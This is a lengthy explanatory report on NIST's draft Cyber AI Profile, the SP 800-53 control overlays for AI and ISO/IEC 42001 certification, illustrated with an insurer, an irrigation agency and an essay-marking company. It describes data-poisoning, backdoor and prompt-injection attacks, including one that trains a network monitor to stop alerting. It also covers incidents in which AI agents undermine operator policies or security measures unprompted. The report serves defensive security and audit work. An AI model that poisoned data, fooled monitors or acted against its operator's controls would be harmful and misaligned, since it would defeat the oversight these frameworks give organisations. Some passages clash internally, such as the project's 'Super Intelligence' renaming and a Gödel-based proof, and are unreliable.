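A high priority doesn't always mean that AI requires something new. GV.SC-07, which covers managing each supplier's risks throughout the relationship, has a high priority of 1 under Secure, but the note beside it begins "standard cybersecurity practices apply". NIST uses this phrase where it found nothing unique to AI and considers the existing programme sufficient. The phrase appears in the Secure notes for 28 of the 52 outcomes in Govern and Identify. For more than half of these outcomes, then, NIST advises applying familiar methods to AI systems, which is encouraging for organisations that hope to extend an existing programme.

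### Four outcomes across the focus areas

The table shortens the draft's notes on four outcomes and gives the priority before each note. The two outcomes on data and network traffic belong to the Identify function, but data protection and monitoring depend on them. A team can't protect data it hasn't listed, or recognise unusual traffic on a network it hasn't mapped.

| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
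|---|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory (ID.AM-02): list software, services and systems | 2: Standard practices apply, but AI inside bought products can be hard to spot | 2: Include models, agents, data, access keys and software interfaces (APIs), with their integrations and permissions | 3: Standard practices apply |
| Supply chain (GV.SC-01): set up a programme for supplier risk | 2: Give the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware | 2: Check training and input data for poisoning and tampering | 2: Standard practices apply; attackers using AI may target suppliers that have inside access |
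| Data protection (ID.AM-07): list data and its metadata | 1: Record the data's origin, the conditions on its use and any changes made for training | 1: Know where data is and what protection it needs; AI can help to find and label it | 3: Standard practices apply |
| Monitoring (ID.AM-03): map authorised network traffic and data flows | 1: Separate AI traffic from other traffic; watch connections to sources of models and datasets | 2: Map the paths of training data and of requests to models, so that anomalies stand out | 2: Standard practices apply; knowing what is normal helps to reveal an attack |

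The best advice on the asset inventory is a list of things to record under Defend, which concerns AI that the security team itself uses. The insurer would look for advice on its pricing model under Secure, which has only the standard phrase and a warning about embedded AI. It should apply the Defend list to all its AI systems.

NIST treats data as a supply-chain component, like a chip or a software library. If the insurer trains its model on claims records bought from a broker, the broker is a supplier whose work needs checking. The Defend note describes an attack on network monitors that keep learning from daily traffic. The attacker repeatedly sets off the alarm but does no damage, until the model learns to treat this behaviour as a false alarm and stops alerting anyone. NIST suggests either preventing the model from learning in this way or validating the data before the model learns from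 it.

The data inventory is the only one of the four with a 1 under both Secure and Defend. The insurer would record which customers agreed to the use of their driving data, and for what purpose. It would also record changes its software makes to the data in memory during training, which an ordinary file inventory would miss. An unexplained change to a dataset can be a sign of poisoning.

Other parts of data protection stay the same. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, gives the example that encrypting a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) is no different from encrypting any other stored data.

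For monitoring, the team sorts traffic into four groups: people inside the organisation, ordinary automated jobs, internal AI tools, and everything from outside. If the insurer's claims assistant starts contacting an unfamiliar server, the team can then tell which system is responsible, but only if the assistant has its own account instead of using an employee's. Under a separate outcome, PR.AA-01, NIST advises giving AI systems unique, traceable identities and rates this 1 under Secure.

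### Current profile, target profile and gap

A CSF profile consists of a *current profile*, which describes where the organisation stands, and a *target profile*, which describes where it wants to be. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), slides for the community of interest that advises on the draft, lists measuring current practices and finding gaps as two of the profile's purposes.

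The method for building a profile comes from CSF 2.0 and doesn't change for AI. The organisation decides what the profile will cover, such as the whole company or just its AI systems. It writes current and target profiles from its policies, inventories, risk registers and test results, then turns the differences between them into an action plan with owners and dates. After carrying out the plan, it updates the profile and repeats the process.

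The current profile is useful only if it describes what people do. If an insurer marks ID.AM-02 as achieved because its policy requires a complete inventory, it will find no gap even if the inventory is incomplete.

Suppose the insurer's inventory lists 400 applications and marks only the pricing model as AI. The security team doubts that it is the only one and decides to look for more. The team first needs to define AI, because NIST deliberately leaves the term undefined in the draft and gives examples ranging from language models to search engines. It settles on any system that has learned from data or that generates text, images or code. It writes the definition down because an auditor will need it to judge whether the list is complete.

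The team then reads a year of software invoices, checks network logs for connections to well-known AI services and asks each department what it uses. It finds 14 more systems. The claims software contains a fraud score that nobody in IT knew about, the personnel department has bought a writing assistant on a company credit card, and an analyst has two experimental models on a server with a copy of the customer database.

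| Part of the profile | Insurer's entry for ID.AM-02 |
|---|---|
| Current state | 400 applications listed, one marked as AI; search in March found 14 more AI systems |
| Target state | By 30 September, every AI system listed with its owner, supplier, model version, data, account, permissions and outside connections |
| Priority | Raised from 2 to 1 because two unlisted models use customer data |
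| Gap | 14 missing systems; no field for model version; no check for AI when the company buys software or builds a model |
| Actions and owners | IT asset manager: add the fields and missing systems. Head of procurement: ask suppliers about AI before purchase and require notice of new AI features. Head of data science: register each model before anyone uses it |
| Evidence | Dated search results, inventory export, supplier answers, quarterly check of ten recent purchases |

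Adding the 14 systems might take a week, but the inventory would soon be out of date again without the changes to purchasing and model development. The clause about new features matters because a supplier can add AI to a product the insurer bought years ago.

Much of the evidence may already exist. For each outcome, NIST repeats the SP 800-53 controls from its crosswalk with CSF 2.0. For ID.AM-02 these include CM-8, the control for component inventories, so an insurer that is already assessed against CM-8 can use the same inventory export for ID.AM-02.

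The complete inventory also helps with other outcomes. For example, NIST advises in the draft's notes on incident plans to restore a stable earlier version of a model, which is possible only if someone has tracked the versions.

Deciding who is responsible for a gap can be harder than finding it. At the insurer, data scientists understand the pricing model, the pricing department decides how to use it, and the security team has no authority over either group. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a session on 12 May favours listing the relevant AI roles beside each outcome: developers, deployers, governance (senior managers and the board) and end users. An organisation could use the list to show an auditor that somebody is responsible for every activity. NIST concedes that its roles may not match a company's actual jobs and that assigning them to every outcome could add needless complexity.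 The insurer avoids this problem by naming its own managers in its table.

### The January workshop and NIST's answers

NIST held a workshop on the draft in January 2026 and published its summary report in August. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the main themes as governance, the profile's stability over time, the ways attackers can reach AI systems, consistent terminology, usability and opportunities for AI-enabled defence.

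Participants supported the project, but their requests were hard to reconcile. According to a NIST blog post, they asked for more on AI agents, use cases such as the security of industrial equipment, and a workbook they could filter. They also asked NIST to avoid guidance so specific that it would soon become outdated. A detailed example about today's AI agents would help a small security team now but might mislead it in two years. NIST also reported that questions about accountability remained unresolved and that participants had trouble testing AI systems.

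The workshop and the public comment period produced more than 1,400 comments. NIST responded with three online working sessions in April and May. Before each session, it published several options and marked the one it preferred, so its responses to the comments so far are proposals.

The biggest proposed change is to drop the priority ratings. Commenters found the levels unclear, wanted to know how NIST had chosen them and asked what it meant for one outcome to have different ratings in different focus areas. NIST considered clearer definitions and a fourth level, but in the April essay it preferred to have no ratings. It argued that priorities differ between, say, hospitals and shops, that they change quickly as AI develops, and that they could conflict with the ratings in another CSF profile the organisation also uses. It also worried that a security manager might struggle to get money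 for something essential if NIST had given it the lowest rating.

These are good reasons, but without the ratings a small team would have no guide to where to start among the 106 outcomes. NIST replies that the notes themselves will help organisations set priorities. It also considered rating how much AI-specific security differs from traditional security, on a scale from "minimal" to "substantial". That scale would probably have been more useful than the original ratings to an organisation with a working security programme, because it would have shown where the programme needed to change.

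NIST also wants to replace the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Commenters objected that companies and regulators already have their own ideas of what is standard. Some added that language models bring risks, such as prompt attacks and theft of model weights, that go beyond what standard controls cover. NIST prefers "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", which is clearer about what it looked for. Under the proposed definition, however, readers' existing security activities are still considered sufficient, within acceptable risk.

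An alternative definition would have reminded organisations to check that their safeguards cover AI components and connections. That reminder would have helped the insurer. It may encrypt its main customer database well, but that encryption does not protect the copy on the analyst's server.

NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the session on 5 May favours adding material on AI agents to the outcomes they affect most. It rejects a separate chapter, which could be hard to apply alongside the rest of the profile. Its examples include an inventory of the tools and outside services each agent can use, and logs of prompts, tool calls, actions and approvals. If the insurer let an agent pay small claims, it would need to list the payment system as one of the agent's tools and record who approved each payment. NIST would treat "zero trust" (verifying every user, device and agent instead of trusting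 any by default) in the same way.

Commenters disagreed about the "AI bill of materials", a list of an AI system's components. Some wanted it for audits and for tracing components, while others thought the standards and tools were too immature. NIST prefers to include it as a supplement to the ordinary software bill of materials. It suggests 14 possible fields, including the model's version and provider, the sources of its training data, its system prompts (the standing instructions it receives) and the outside AI services it uses. NIST would also give the supply chain its own section, and it proposes to publish an Excel workbook alongside the final PDF.

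### Status of the draft

NIST planned to release the next version, the initial public draft, in 2026, but it had not appeared by 14 November. On that date, the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed only the December 2025 draft and an earlier concept paper. The December draft keeps "AI" in its title.

The version names are easy to confuse. The December document is the "initial preliminary draft", but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy called it the "initial public draft", even though two of its initiatives commented on it. NIST's roadmap also includes a third workshop, a final version and possibly a second public draft.

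Organisations can use the preliminary draft now, but they shouldn't rely heavily on its ratings. The insurer wrote down its own reason for raising ID.AM-02 from a 2 to a 1, and that reason will still be valid if NIST removes its rating.

### Outside the profile's scope

Megas and colleagues exclude "considerations beyond cybersecurity" from the profile. The draft gives setting insurance premiums as an example of AI use under Secure. Suppose the insurer's pricing model sets higher premiums for people in one neighbourhood than for people elsewhere with the same driving record and risk of a claim. If nobody has stolen the model, poisoned its data or changed its output, the insurer could achieve all 106 outcomes and still overcharge people in that neighbourhood.

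A few notes come close to addressing this problem. NIST advises organisations to consider biases in the data they use for evaluation, and warns that accuracy is often an incomplete measure of a model's performance. Under Secure, it gives a 1 to telling users about an AI system's limits and what to do when it makes mistakes. CSF 2.0 also has an outcome on legal duties, including privacy and civil liberties, but only as they relate to cybersecurity. None of these covers comparing premiums between groups of customers, which would come under Measure in the AI RMF.

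NIST intends to link the profile to the AI RMF, but left the AI RMF out of the draft's references because it was under revision. For now, the insurer has to link them itself, and the simplest way is to keep one inventory entry for the pricing model and attach both the security and fairness tests to it.

The profile also lacks the detail an engineer would need to configure a system. Under PR.AA-05, for example, NIST advises giving AI agents only the permissions they need, but doesn't specify how an agent should request more access or how an assessor should test the limits. NIST is leaving that detail to its SP 800-53 control overlays.

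## SP 800-53 control overlays for AI systems

An overlay adapts an SP 800-53 baseline to a particular technology, sector or setting. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) explains that an overlay can add controls to the baseline, modify or remove existing ones, and fill in values that NIST left blank.

An overlay for unattended weather sensors, for example, could drop the control on locking idle screens, because nobody sits in front of a sensor. It could also add a control on tamper-proof casings and fill in "every six months" where a control leaves the inspection interval blank. An agency would apply the overlay to its baseline and then make any further changes its own sensors need.

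Any group can write an overlay. NIST is writing a series for AI, and NIST doesn't require anyone to use it.

### Five use cases and one outline

NIST published the concept paper for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) in August 2025. The project has been called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) since October 2026. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes five uses of AI, which NIST plans to cover in four volumes.

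| Use case | What it covers | Planned volume |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | Models that predict, classify or recommend from past data, for example in credit decisions | IR 8605A |
| Generative AI | Staff using a language model to summarise documents or analyse data | IR 8605B |
| Developers | Organisations that build models; matches controls to NIST's existing advice on secure development and misuse | IR 8605C |
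| Single agent | One system that plans and acts towards a goal with limited supervision | IR 8605D |
| Multiple agents | Several agents that coordinate their actions | IR 8605D |

A separate document, IR 8605, will explain the method. So far NIST has written up only part of the predictive AI volume, in an annotated outline for its January workshop on the Cyber AI Profile (NIST, 2026). It planned to release IR 8605 and IR 8605A as public drafts by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027, resources permitting. The project page, updated on 20 October, still listed only the concept paper and the outline. Everything below about specific controls could therefore change.

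### Where the threats come from

Under NIST's proposed method, an organisation identifies how it uses AI, assesses the security risks of that use, selects and adjusts controls for those risks, and then compares the result with the controls it already has. For the risk assessment, NIST takes its list of things that could go wrong from its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort attacks first by whether the target is predictive or generative AI, and then by what the attacker wants to damage. The predictive list has four classes:

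- Availability violations include data poisoning, model poisoning and energy-latency attacks.
- Integrity violations include evasion, targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning.
- Privacy compromises are model extraction, data reconstruction, membership inference and property inference.
- Supply chain attacks have one entry, model poisoning.

Generative AI has the same four classes and a fifth, misuse violations. It also has attacks of its own, such as prompt injection and prompt extraction.

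Each attack has a number, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. Under each control in the outline, NIST lists the numbers of the attacks that the control is relevant to, so a security team can look up a control to see why it is there or look up an attack to see which controls deal with it. An attack can call for many controls. Pillitteri and Vassilev's example for model poisoning names eleven and ends with an ellipsis.

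The eleven controls that NIST has written up cite ten of the 15 numbered entries in the predictive index. Backdoor poisoning and energy-latency attacks are among the five with no control yet. These gaps are probably temporary, because NIST lists another 48 controls and enhancements that it may include. Some of the matches look like mistakes. For example, NIST links its denial-of-service control only to model extraction, which compromises privacy rather than availability.

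On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the attack list's next edition, SP 2400-102, which is open for comment until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents and has a separate index for them. The overlay project still cites the 2025 edition, but the new index is the obvious source of threats for the volume on agents. Anyone who copies attack numbers into a risk register should also record the edition.

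A list of attacks leaves out flaws that cause failures without an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such flaws, giving inaccuracy as an example, and the overlays, which focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability, mostly leave them out too. One exception is in the notes on CM-4, the control on analysing a change before making it, where NIST warns that a minor configuration change could introduce bias or drift or make a predictive model less accurate. An agency that follows this advice will catch some ordinary errors, but only those that arrive with a change.

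### Four controls for a predictive model

The outline's two worked examples are a tool that screens job applicants and a predictive maintenance model that reads sensor data, predicts which machines will fail and opens work orders. Suppose a federal agency uses such a model for 300 irrigation pumps. After each visit, an engineer records what was wrong with the pump, and the agency retrains the model on these records.

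NIST assumes the agency has already implemented the moderate baseline. Of the eleven controls in the outline, five belong to that baseline and six are additions.

**AC-6, least privilege** (AC-06 in the outline), ordinarily requires that people and programs get only the access they need for their assigned tasks. NIST extends this to models, AI agents and the automated pipelines that prepare data and train models. It suggests giving the training pipeline, the live model and the monitoring software separate accounts, each limited to particular datasets, model files and computers. The pump agency could let the training account read the repair records but not alter them, and give the live model no access to them. Poisoning the training data becomes harder when fewer accounts can change it.

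**CM-2 (baseline configuration)** requires an organisation to keep an up-to-date, approved description of how its system is set up. For most systems this covers servers, operating systems and applications. NIST adds machine-learning libraries, the model's architecture, the data pipeline and the model's configuration files. One entry for the pumps would be the probability of failure at which the software opens a work order, say 60%. If someone raised it to 95%, the software would keep running without error messages, but failing pumps would go unrepaired. Comparing the current settings with the approved configuration would reveal the change.

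**RA-5, vulnerability monitoring and scanning.** The organisation scans its systems for known weaknesses and repairs what it finds. SP 800-53 leaves the frequency blank, and RA-5 is the only one of the eleven controls for which NIST proposes a value. It proposes scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation sets according to risk. The scans should cover machine-learning frameworks and specialised libraries, which developers update often and which a general office scanner may not recognise. Scanning these libraries also protects the configuration, which includes them.

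**SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration**, requires the organisation to stop information from leaving without permission and to test at chosen intervals whether it can. The number in brackets marks a control enhancement, an optional strengthening of a basic control. This one isn't in the moderate baseline, so the overlay adds it to protect the model weights and training data. Many organisations already watch for large file transfers, but NIST points out that information about a model and its data can also leave through normal use of the application. The organisation therefore has to consider what the model's answers reveal and to whom, as well as who can copy the file.

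NIST didn't change the requirement's wording in any of the eleven controls. Apart from the scanning frequency, all its adjustments are in the "discussion", the explanatory text that follows each requirement in SP 800-53. Assessors judge organisations against the requirement, not the discussion, which is guidance. An agency could therefore pass an assessment of AC-6 without having thought about its training pipeline, unless it wrote the AI details into its own security plan.

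### How the controls enter a federal authorisation

The official who authorises a federal system decides mainly from three documents, and an overlay affects all of them.

The *system security plan* describes the system, sets the boundary of what the official is asked to authorise, and explains how the agency meets each control. A good entry for AC-6 would name the training account and list the datasets it can read, rather than say "access follows agency policy", so that an assessor can check it.

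The *security assessment report* contains the assessor's findings. NIST's assessment guide, SP 800-53A, gives assessors three methods: they examine documents and records, interview people and test how things work. Pillitteri and Vassilev count the chance to reuse this guide among the advantages of building on SP 800-53. For the pump model, the work might look like this:

| Control | Examine | Interview | Test |
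|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6 | List of accounts, their permissions and who approved them | The administrator who grants access; the head of data science | Use the training account to try to alter a dummy repair record |
| CM-2 | Approved configuration and change records | The engineer who releases new versions of the model | Compare the live model's settings with the approved ones |
| RA-5 | Scan reports and repair tickets since the last model change | The staff who run the scans | Run a scan and check that it covers the machine-learning libraries |
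| SC-7(10) | Results of earlier exfiltration tests | The network administrator | Try to send a harmless marked file out of the system |

Interviews are important because they can reveal problems that are missing from the records. Even if the change records are in perfect order, the engineer might explain that urgent fixes go straight from a laptop to the live model. The assessor marks each item "satisfied" or "other than satisfied".

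The *plan of action and milestones* lists the open weaknesses. If the assessor finds that the sensor supplier's support account can copy the model weights, the agency enters that weakness with the person responsible, the resources needed, and the steps with their dates, such as removing the permission by 15 January and checking the supplier's other accounts by 28 February. The official then reads all three documents and can authorise the system, attach conditions or refuse. A weakness with an owner and a credible date often doesn't prevent authorisation, though one that lets an outsider switch off the pumps probably would.

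The evidence is harder to get when a supplier provides the model. NIST assumes that the same methods apply to its development and testing controls whether the agency trains the model inside the boundary, another team in the agency trains it or a vendor delivers it. But the agency can't interview the vendor's engineers unless the contract allows it. For cloud services, it may be able to reuse evidence from FedRAMP, the government's shared programme for assessing cloud suppliers. Companies that sell AI to the military should expect further questions. According to Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to create its own security assessment framework for the AI it buys.

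Private companies don't need authorisation, but they can use the same three documents. A security team that keeps a risk register and a list of audit findings already has most of the information needed for the third.

### Existing controls and AI agents

NIST starts from SP 800-53 mainly because the controls an AI system needs will, in Pillitteri and Vassilev's words, "largely be similar to those required for any type of software". An AI model runs on servers, reads from databases and answers requests over a network, and an attacker who takes over the server does not need to attack the model itself. Many organisations also already know the catalogue and have staff who can assess systems against it. Pillitteri and Vassilev add that much existing AI security guidance is very high-level, while organisations need guidance that different assessors can apply consistently.

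This argument holds up well for the pump model, where all four controls used existing ideas and only had to cover more accounts, settings, libraries and exits.

CM-2 is harder to apply to AI agents. ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and Its Just the Beginning* (2025) quotes Melissa Ruzzi, director of AI at the security company AppOmni, on systems in which one AI directs others. She objected that AI sets some of the parameters in such systems, so people can't control them as deterministically as some of NIST's guidance suggests. She was discussing the draft Cyber AI Profile, but her objection applies at least as strongly to CM-2, because an approved list of settings is of limited use if the system legitimately changes them during the day.

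A second difficulty is that an agent can do damage with no attacker involved, so a list of attacks is a poor guide to such incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that compromise the operator's policies or security measures, although neither the operator nor an adversary told them to. "Control" here means human control over the agent. According to the paper, these incidents bring "novel considerations" for prevention, response and reporting.

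Suppose the irrigation agency replaces its model with an agent that also orders spare parts. Under AC-6, the agent may use the purchasing system and nothing else. If it misreads a faulty sensor and orders 40 new pumps, least privilege won't stop it, because it has permission to place orders. A spending limit or a second person's approval would stop the order, and SP 800-53 includes a control that requires two people to approve an action. The catalogue is more useful for agents than its critics suggest, if the agency considers what the agent could do with each permission as well as whether it needs the permission.

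FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, takes a similar position in its comment to the government on agent security. It says the lessons agencies learned from networked computing about access control, supply chains and attribution apply directly to AI agents, but warns that agents can make attacks more powerful and harder to notice.

The objection applies most strongly to the assessment, because a passed test is weaker evidence for an agent. If an assessor finds that the training account can't alter a record, that will remain true unless somebody changes the account's permissions. But an agent that handles a request properly ten times may handle it differently the eleventh time. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The federal process already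 includes monitoring after authorisation. This step matters more for an agent, and it has to include logs of what the agent did and limits that stop it while someone checks.

In its outline, NIST asks for suggestions of controls that SP 800-53 doesn't contain, so the overlays may go beyond the existing catalogue. But NIST plans to release the volume on agents last, and an agency that wants to deploy an AI agent now will have to adapt the controls itself.

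## ISO/IEC 42001 added to an ISO/IEC 27001 programme

None of the NIST documents provides a certificate for AI work, so a company that wants one usually turns to ISO/IEC 42001. The standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), applies the management-system approach of ISO/IEC 27001 to AI. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it, so a law firm that only buys AI tools can be certified, as can the companies that build them.

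Security staff who know ISO/IEC 27001 will recognise most of ISO/IEC 42001. Both standards follow ISO's "harmonised structure", so they share clause numbers, common definitions and much of the same wording. For example, clause 9.2 covers internal audit in both, and clause 10.2 covers correcting failures.

Suppose a 120-person company sells essay-marking software to schools. The software suggests a mark, and the teacher accepts or changes it. The company has been certified to ISO/IEC 27001 for four years, and two large customers now want it certified to ISO/IEC 42001 as well.

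### What the company can reuse

Clauses 1 to 3 contain the introduction and definitions, and the requirements begin at clause 4.

| Clause | What the marking company reuses | What it has to create |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Its method for listing legal duties and interested parties | A scope for the AI management system; a statement of its role for each AI system; pupils and teachers on the list of interested parties |
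| 5 Leadership | Its steering committee and its way of assigning roles | An AI policy; named people who decide about AI |
| 6 Planning | Its risk scale and the formats of its treatment plan and Statement of Applicability | AI risks in the register; impact assessments; AI objectives; entries for the AI controls |
| 7 Support | Document control, training records, communication plan | Evidence that the relevant staff understand AI |
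| 8 Operation | Change approvals and supplier checks | Repeated AI risk and impact assessments; records of how it builds, tests and releases models |
| 9 Performance evaluation | Internal audit programme and management review | Measurements of how the AI performs; an internal auditor who can question them |
| 10 Improvement | Corrective action procedure | Very little, apart from entering AI failures in it |

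*How to integrate ISO 42001 and ISO 27001*, a guide by the consultancy Advisera, lists clauses 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10 as those where an organisation can use the same documents and processes for both standards. The list omits clauses 6 and 8, which cover the work on risk.

Document control is the easiest part to reuse. The company already gives each policy a version number, an approver and a review date, and it can manage the AI policy the same way. In management reviews, the executives who meet twice a year to discuss security incidents and audit results also need to discuss how often teachers overrule the software.

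Both standards define corrective action as removing the cause of a failure so that it does not happen again, so it carries over almost unchanged. If the software gives high marks to essays that pupils have padded with long words, lowering those marks by hand corrects the error, but the company also has to find out why the model rewards long words and change the training or the tests.

Internal audit is harder to reuse than it looks. The company's auditor can check whether someone approved a release, but may not be able to tell whether the test behind the approval was adequate. The company can train the auditor or use a data scientist from another team, provided that person does not audit their own work.

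### AI impact assessment

The only numbered clauses in ISO/IEC 42001 with no counterpart in ISO/IEC 27001 are 6.1.4, on planning the AI impact assessment process, and 8.4, on carrying it out. ISO/IEC defines the assessment as a formal, documented process by which an organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses the impacts of AI on individuals, groups and societies.

The organisation then uses the results in the AI risk assessment in clause 6.1.2. The marking company might find in an impact assessment that its software gives pupils who have recently learned English lower marks than their teachers would. That harms the pupils whether or not anyone complains. In the risk assessment, the company also considers how likely the problem is to recur, what it would cost in lost contracts, and who will deal with it.

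*AI system impact assessment*, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on how to do this. Nobody needs to follow it to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it has an annex on using the two together and a template. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) divides the written assessment into the system and its uses, the data, the algorithms and models, the place of deployment, the people affected, the benefits and harms, and the measures in response. For the essay software, a short version could go like this:

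- **Uses.** The intended use is to suggest marks to a teacher. An unintended but foreseeable one is a school sorting pupils into ability groups by the software's marks alone.
- **Data and model.** Teachers in 60 schools marked the training essays, and few of the pupils were recent learners of English.
- **Deployment.** Schools in England and Ireland use the software for essays in English by pupils aged 11 to 16.
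- **People affected.** Pupils feel the effects directly. Teachers and parents have an interest too.
- **Benefits and harms.** Pupils get comments the same day, but recent learners of English score on average four points out of 100 below the teachers' marks.
- **Measures.** The company collects more essays from these pupils, warns schools about the gap and blocks the export of marks no teacher has reviewed.

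The four-point gap is useful only if someone has decided beforehand how large a gap is acceptable. The guidance includes steps for setting thresholds and for identifying sensitive uses that need closer attention. If the company had set a limit of two points, this result would require an action plan. Without a limit, a manager under pressure to release the product could call four points small.

ISOQAR's *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), from a British certification body, advises organisations to assess each intended use and each reasonably foreseeable misuse. This is a lot of work for a company with many products. The privacy team may be able to help, since European companies already write data protection impact assessments for risky uses of personal data. ISO/IEC 42005 also has an annex on aligning the various assessments. But a privacy assessment of the essay software would mostly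 concern pupils' personal data, and might not compare the marks of different groups.

### The 38 controls in Annex A

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 AI controls in nine groups, numbered A.2 to A.10, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing them. Some guides list ten groups because A.6 has two parts with separate objectives. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which matches the controls with a Singaporean testing framework, lists all 38 by number and title.

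| Group | Controls | What a security programme usually has already | What is new for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | A policy and a yearly review | The AI policy, and a check for conflicts with other policies |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Named roles; often a whistleblowing channel | A way for staff to report concerns about AI without reprisals |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | A list of computers and software | Lists of datasets, models, tools and the expertise each system needs |
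| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Privacy assessments at most | All of it |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Change control and secure development | Design records, tests against release criteria, monitoring and event logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Data classification and access rules | Origin, quality and preparation of the data |
| A.8 Information for others | 4 | Notices about security breaches | Instructions and limits for users; a way for outsiders to report harm |
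| A.9 Use | 3 | Rules on acceptable use | Approved purposes and human oversight |
| A.10 Third parties | 3 | Supplier contracts and reviews | A division of AI responsibilities among suppliers, the company and its customers |

According to ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Gap Analysis* (2025), a dataset's record under control A.4.3 should include its origin, the date of the last change, how people labelled it, its intended use and known biases. For a model that marks pupils' essays, a security inventory might describe the essays as "confidential, stored in Dublin, 400 gigabytes". That is enough information to protect the essays, but it isn't enough to explain why the model marks some pupils too low.

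None of the 38 controls has "inventory" in its title. NIST's crosswalk between the AI RMF and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 matches GOVERN 1.6, on the inventory of AI systems, with the group B.4 guidance on data, tools, computing and people. A company still needs one list of its AI systems, because without it neither the company nor the auditor can tell whether the scope is complete. The marking company's list should include AI it buys, such as the chatbot its support team uses.

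The company records its choice of controls in a Statement of Applicability, as it does for ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC adds in notes that the statement must reflect every identified risk and that organisations may include their own controls. A law firm that only buys AI could exclude control A.6.2.3, on documenting design and development, giving the reason "we develop no AI systems". The marking company can't give that reason because it builds its own model. It might add its own control that forbids training on a school's essays without the school's consent.

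Advisera's *ISO 42001 vs. ISO 27001* notes that the two standards have very similar Statements of Applicability. The company could put the 93 security controls and the 38 AI controls in one spreadsheet, but giving each Statement its own version number is sensible because a certificate normally cites the version the auditor examined.

### Scope and the first audit

Certification starts with the scope, a statement of which AI systems, activities and parts of the organisation the certificate will cover. The British certification body BSI, which sells this certification, rightly warns in *The Next Step for ISO/IEC 27001 Organizations* that an ISO/IEC 27001 scope does not automatically extend to AI and that the company needs a separate scope statement.

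ISOQAR recommends stating in the scope the organisation's role, the boundaries of the AI use and the revision of the Statement of Applicability. One of its sample scopes covers a single platform for checking sales and marketing data, used only by the operations managers of two teams. A company with that scope could truthfully advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if no outsider had examined any of its other AI systems. *ISO 42001 for Internal Auditors*, a software vendor's guide, describes narrowing the scope to avoid hard-to-audit systems as a common strategy but gives no figures.

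The marking company defines its scope as "development, hosting and support of the essay-marking software", in its roles as AI developer and AI provider. It excludes the support team's chatbot and writes down why.

In **stage 1**, the auditor reads the documents and decides whether the company is ready for a full audit. The auditor also checks that internal audits and management reviews are under way, so the company has to run its management system for a while before applying. If the company has no impact assessment for the essay software, the auditor will point this out while there is still time to write one.

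In **Stage 2**, the auditor checks what the organisation does in practice. The auditor might pick release 5.2 of the marking model and ask to see its requirements, test report, approval and logs, then interview the engineer who released it. SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, another vendor's guide, names two common gaps at this point: approvals that are required on paper but not enforced by the release software, and rollback criteria that nobody has rehearsed. To find the first, the auditor can ask the engineer to show what happens when someone tries to release a model without approval.

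A **nonconformity** is a failure to meet a requirement. One missing training record out of ten would probably be minor, and the company could get its certificate with an accepted plan to fix it. Having no impact assessment for the only product in scope would be major, and the certification body would have to verify the company's correction before issuing the certificate. If the body cannot verify the correction within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2.

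### Surveillance and renewal

Yearly surveillance audits during the certificate's three-year term cover only part of the system. Before the term ends, the company needs a fuller recertification audit. People often confuse the two. For example, Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* uses both terms for the same March 2026 audit, in which the auditor found no nonconformities.

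AI products can change a great deal in a year. If the marking company launches a spoken-language test in March, its certificate does not cover the test until the certification body agrees to extend the scope, which may require a separate audit. A customer who buys the test in April should therefore read the certificate's scope, even if the certificate is valid until the following year.

### The documents an auditor asks for

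The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that the Statement of Applicability is widely considered the most important document and the auditor's main starting point. Its list of the other documents is similar to the one in Standards Australia's *Spotlight on: AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. ISO Docs' *ISO 42001 Audit Checklist* adds the register of AI systems. The examples below are for the marking company.

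| Document | Adequate evidence | Inadequate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope statement | Names the product, the company's roles and the offices | "All AI activities", when the company has examined only one product |
| AI policy | Has the chief executive's signature and states who may approve a release | A template with another company's name still in it |
| Roles and responsibilities | Names the person who can withdraw the marking model | "The AI team is responsible" |
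| Register of AI systems | Twelve systems, bought ones included, each with an owner and date of last update | Only the models the data scientists built |
| Risk assessment and treatment plan | "Recent learners of English get marks that are too low", with likelihood, impact on pupils, owner and deadline | "AI bias: medium" |
| Statement of Applicability | Gives a reason for each control and links it to a risk | "Not applicable" 11 times, with no reasons |
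| Impact assessment | Names the groups of pupils, gives the measured gap and lists changes that require a new assessment | The privacy form with "AI" added to its title |
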